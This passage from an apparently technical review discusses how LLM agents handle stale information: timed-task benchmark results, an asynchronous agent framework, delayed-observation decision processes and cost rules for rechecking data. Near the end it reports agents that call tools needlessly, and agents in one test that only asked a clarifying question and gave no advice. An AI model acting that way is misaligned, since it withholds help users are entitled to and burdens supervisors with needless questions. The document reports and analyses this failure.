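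The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so if the model thinks for four minutes, four minutes pass in the simulation. In one task, the agent must message several colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. The grading software compares every action that changes something with a list of expected actions. It checks that dependent actions come in the right order and that each timed action falls within a tolerance window. Reading takes simulated time but doesn't lower the score.

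The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the original models solved in a single attempt. "Execution" tasks need a long series of actions, "Adaptability" tasks need a response to a change, and "Time" tasks have deadlines.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
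| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's results on everything in the table except meeting deadlines. To separate slowness from poor judgment, Froger and colleagues reran the Time tasks as if thinking took no time. GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness was therefore a large part of the problem, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks. Some tasks required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the agent software could not perform because it took one step at a time.

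An agent could plan around its own slowness if it knew how slow it was. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models judge this poorly because they observe tokens rather than elapsed time. Given two tasks chosen so that apparent complexity was a poor guide to running time, models picked the longer one no more often than they would by guessing.

Results for newer models are incomplete. The latest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from September 2025. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.6% of the English Adaptability tasks in at least one of three attempts, but the study left out the Time tasks. The best single-attempt score in the original paper was 42%. The 75.6% figure doesn't show how far models have improved since then, because a model with a 42% chance on each of three independent attempts would succeed at least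 once 80% of the time.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) included Time tasks in its test subset of 128 tasks, 32 of each of four kinds. It tested a multi-agent system in which a worker agent can stop at any step and ask the orchestrator to change its goal, tools or budget. Each request includes the agent's progress, the proposed change and the evidence for it. With Gemini 3 Flash, the multi-agent system solved 12 of the 32 Time tasks, compared with eight for a single agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both solved nine Time tasks, though the multi-agent system solved 15 Adaptability tasks and the single agent 12.

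They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the orchestrator. After each request, the model judges whether one of the orchestrator's earlier decisions caused the problem. An unclear goal counts against the orchestrator, but a user's change of mind doesn't. If the orchestrator was at fault, the model writes a suggestion, and training moves the orchestrator toward the choice it would make if it saw that suggestion. Success on the Time tasks rose from 10.0% to 20.6% after imitation of expert examples, and to 31.3% after the full training. Without the suggestions, it reached only 23.4%. The training taught the orchestrator to delegate better but did not directly teach the workers to notice changes.

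Current models still miss deadlines in other tests. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in SimuHome, a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and Codex with OpenAI's Astra or Sol models met them all in 8.

### Taking in news in the middle of a thought

An agent that can read notifications only between steps may spend minutes finishing a line of reasoning that is already obsolete. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents AsyncLLM, a framework that removes this limit. It runs several copies of one model at the same time. Each copy writes to its own block of memory and can see selected blocks written by others. If a correction arrives while a copy is reasoning, the software puts it in a block that copy can see, and the correction affects the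 next token the copy generates.

The difficulty is that a model's memory records where each token stands in the text, and inserting a new block shifts everything after it. Recomputing the shifted part each time would be slow. Many models encode position by rotating vectors. If q is the vector for the token being generated at position i, k is the vector for an earlier token at position j, and ρ(v, n) means "v rotated for position n", then the match between them is

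⟨ρ(q, i), ρ(k, j)⟩ = ⟨ρ(q, i − j), k⟩

Because only the distance i − j matters, the software can leave the stored vectors unchanged and rotate the new one to suit each block. Yakushev and colleagues developed corresponding methods for newer models that store part of their memory differently.

In a basic test, the agent started on an incomplete math problem or a faulty image and received the correction partway through. It could use the correction without special training. Its accuracy fell when the correction came late, partly because it had sometimes already answered.

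A test on 34 system-monitoring tasks is closer to a pipeline. The agent read logs as they arrived and had to spot problems such as memory leaks. One copy of the model briefly checked each new section of the logs and passed on anything notable, while another reasoned about it in the background. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Agent | Correct | Model steps | Share of the log seen before answering |
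|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, answers at the end | 21 of 34 | 8,452 | 100% |
| One step at a time, may answer early | 16 of 34 | 6,641 | 59% |
| One step at a time, may skip parts of the log | 9 of 34 | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 of 34 | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM found nearly as many problems as the slowest agent in less than half the steps. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance in a set this small. The agents also needed an instruction to ignore unrelated oddities. Without it, the model spent so long reasoning about them that it fell behind the live log, and accuracy dropped below 10%.

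AsyncLLM can deliver only the updates that another system sends, so an agent that has read a database record would still need something to monitor that record for changes. Running several copies also creates a race condition inside the agent. Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast copy may act before a slower one can flag a problem. They leave training models to work this way for future research, so nobody yet knows how much it would help.

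### Deciding from a state that is two steps old

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, studied observations that arrive late long before language models existed. They usually start from a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, so an agent that sees the current state doesn't need the history.

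An agent that receives information late may need to remember its own recent actions to choose the next one well. Suppose a bicycle shop's ordering agent sees stock counts two hours late. Each hour the shop sells either one bicycle or none, with equal probability, and anything the agent orders arrives within the hour. The latest count is three. If the agent has ordered two bicycles since that count was taken, the shop now has five (25%), four (50%) or three (25%). If it has ordered none, the shop has three, two or one, with the same probabilities. An agent that looks only at the count can't tell whether it has already ordered, and may order the same two bicycles again.

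The remedy is to treat the last observed state and the actions taken since as one enlarged state. With a delay of two steps, where s is the state and a the action, the enlarged state at step t is

z(t) = [s(t−2), a(t−2), a(t−1)]

The agent now takes action a(t), and the next observation arrives:

z(t+1) = [s(t−1), a(t−1), a(t)]

The agent knows both actions in z(t+1). The probability of each value of s(t−1) depends only on s(t−2) and a(t−2), which are both in z(t). The next enlarged state therefore depends only on the present one and the new action, so the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. With a delay of d steps, the enlarged state must include the last d actions, so the number of enlarged states grows quickly with the delay. With ten stock levels and three possible orders, a delay of two steps gives 90 enlarged states and a delay of ten gives about 590,000.

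Language-model agents can use the same principle by combining an old reading with a log of their actions since then. Kubernetes' new check guards against the same mistake when it stops a controller from creating a fourth copy of a program. But the method assumes a fixed, known delay. If delays vary, every reading needs a timestamp so that the agent can tell which of its actions came later. The log also omits other agents' actions. The probabilities have to account for those actions, so they shift whenever the other agents change their behavior.

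Methods for teams let agents share more information with each other. In *CoDe* (2025), agents send numerical messages that represent what they intend to do, and each receiver weighs them by age and by relevance to its own intentions. Performance stayed stable across the delays tested. Removing either kind of weighting made the team less robust. Removing intent did more harm than removing age, probably because a plan stays valid longer than an observation.

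The team did slightly worse when every message was equally late than when delays varied. The equal delay reduced the weight of every message, so the agents relied more on themselves and cooperated less. Automatically penalizing messages for their age can therefore discard the best information available.

CoDe's agents learn together and exchange numbers, so an old message can have 40% of its normal influence. A language-model agent deciding whether to make a payment can't discount a message this way, because it must either pay or not. Written messages also go out of date at different rates. A stock report loses its value within minutes, but an instruction never to pay a certain supplier should keep its full force until somebody withdraws it. Agents from different companies also can't learn a shared weighting, because they don't train together.

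### When is it worth looking again?

An agent could look again before every action, but looking has a cost. A simple rule is to look again when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that a change has made the planned action wrong, L is the loss from the wrong action, and c is the cost of looking, including the delay.

Suppose an agent read a supplier's bank details three minutes ago, and these details change once a month on average. The formula from the first section gives a risk of about 0.007% that they have changed since. Checking again costs one cent. If the agent is about to send 800 euros that nobody could recover, the expected loss is 5.6 cents, so it should check. If it is drafting a letter in which a mistake would cost 50 cents to correct, the expected loss is a tiny fraction of a cent, so it should carry on without checking. The table repeats the calculation for facts that change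 faster.

| Average time between changes | Chance of a change in 3 minutes | Expected loss on the payment | Expected loss on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.007% | 5.6 cents | 0.003 cents |
| 1 day | 0.2% | 1.66 euros | 0.1 cents |
| 10 minutes | 26% | 207 euros | 13 cents |

A check is worthwhile before the payment in every row. Before the draft, it seems worthwhile only in the last row, and only if the letter goes out immediately. If approval takes an hour, there is about a 99.8% chance that the fact will change before the letter is sent, whether or not the agent checks now. The new reading would also go out of date, so the agent should check just before sending.

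Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss, even for a payment. If the bank would reverse a wrong transfer for 50 euros, the expected loss in the first row falls to 0.35 cents and the check is no longer worthwhile. The rule also assumes that the agent acts on what it finds. In the test by Su and colleagues, agents that had checked the clock dropped the outdated plan in only 50 of 92 answers. At that rate, a check is worth little more than half as much as the rule assumes.

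Software can calculate the rate of change from a record's history, and a developer can assign a typical loss to each tool, so the language model doesn't have to estimate either. Rough figures are often enough. For example, checking the bank details before the 800-euro payment would still be worthwhile if they changed only a fifth as often as assumed.

### Checking and asking too much

Agents can also make the opposite error of checking for new information when they don't need to. In TicToc, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool on nearly every question, whether or not people thought it necessary. Cheng and colleagues designed a score that reveals this error, but many benchmarks don't penalize it. Gaia2 doesn't deduct points for extra reads, so training an agent on its tasks that have no deadlines would do little to discourage them.

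Frequent checking can also disrupt the work. Feng and colleagues compared their system, in which workers ask for changes themselves, with one in which the orchestrator reviewed the work every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent reviews improved results on the Adaptability tasks but could lower overall success by interrupting the work. When they withdrew tools at random, the workers that asked for help themselves recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. But workers can notice a missing tool more easily than an outdated fact, so silent changes may still require scheduled checks or an automatic version check.

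Another way to reduce unnecessary reads is to start with a check that uses fewer resources and reread the source only if that check fails, as Zhou and colleagues did in their fault-injection study.

Asking a person a question takes much more time and attention than rereading the data. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them based on outdated information. It asks its supervisor about 18 of those 20 (90%) and, by mistake, about 98 of the other 980 (10%). The supervisor gets 116 questions a day, 98 of them unnecessary, and may soon start approving the agent's decisions without reading the questions. An agent can also ask a question instead of helping. In Su's test, six answers that correctly dropped the old appointment still failed because they only asked which event the user meant and offered no advice for the evening.

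The same rule applies to asking a person, which costs more than checking the source. If answering takes a minute of somebody's time, worth perhaps 50 cents, the 5.6-cent risk on the bank details justifies checking but not asking. For a fact that changes daily, the expected loss of 1.66 euros would justify either, but checking is 50 times cheaper and is usually enough. Asking is worth the cost when the source is unavailable, when two sources disagree, or when the new reading shows a change that the agent has no authority to resolve.
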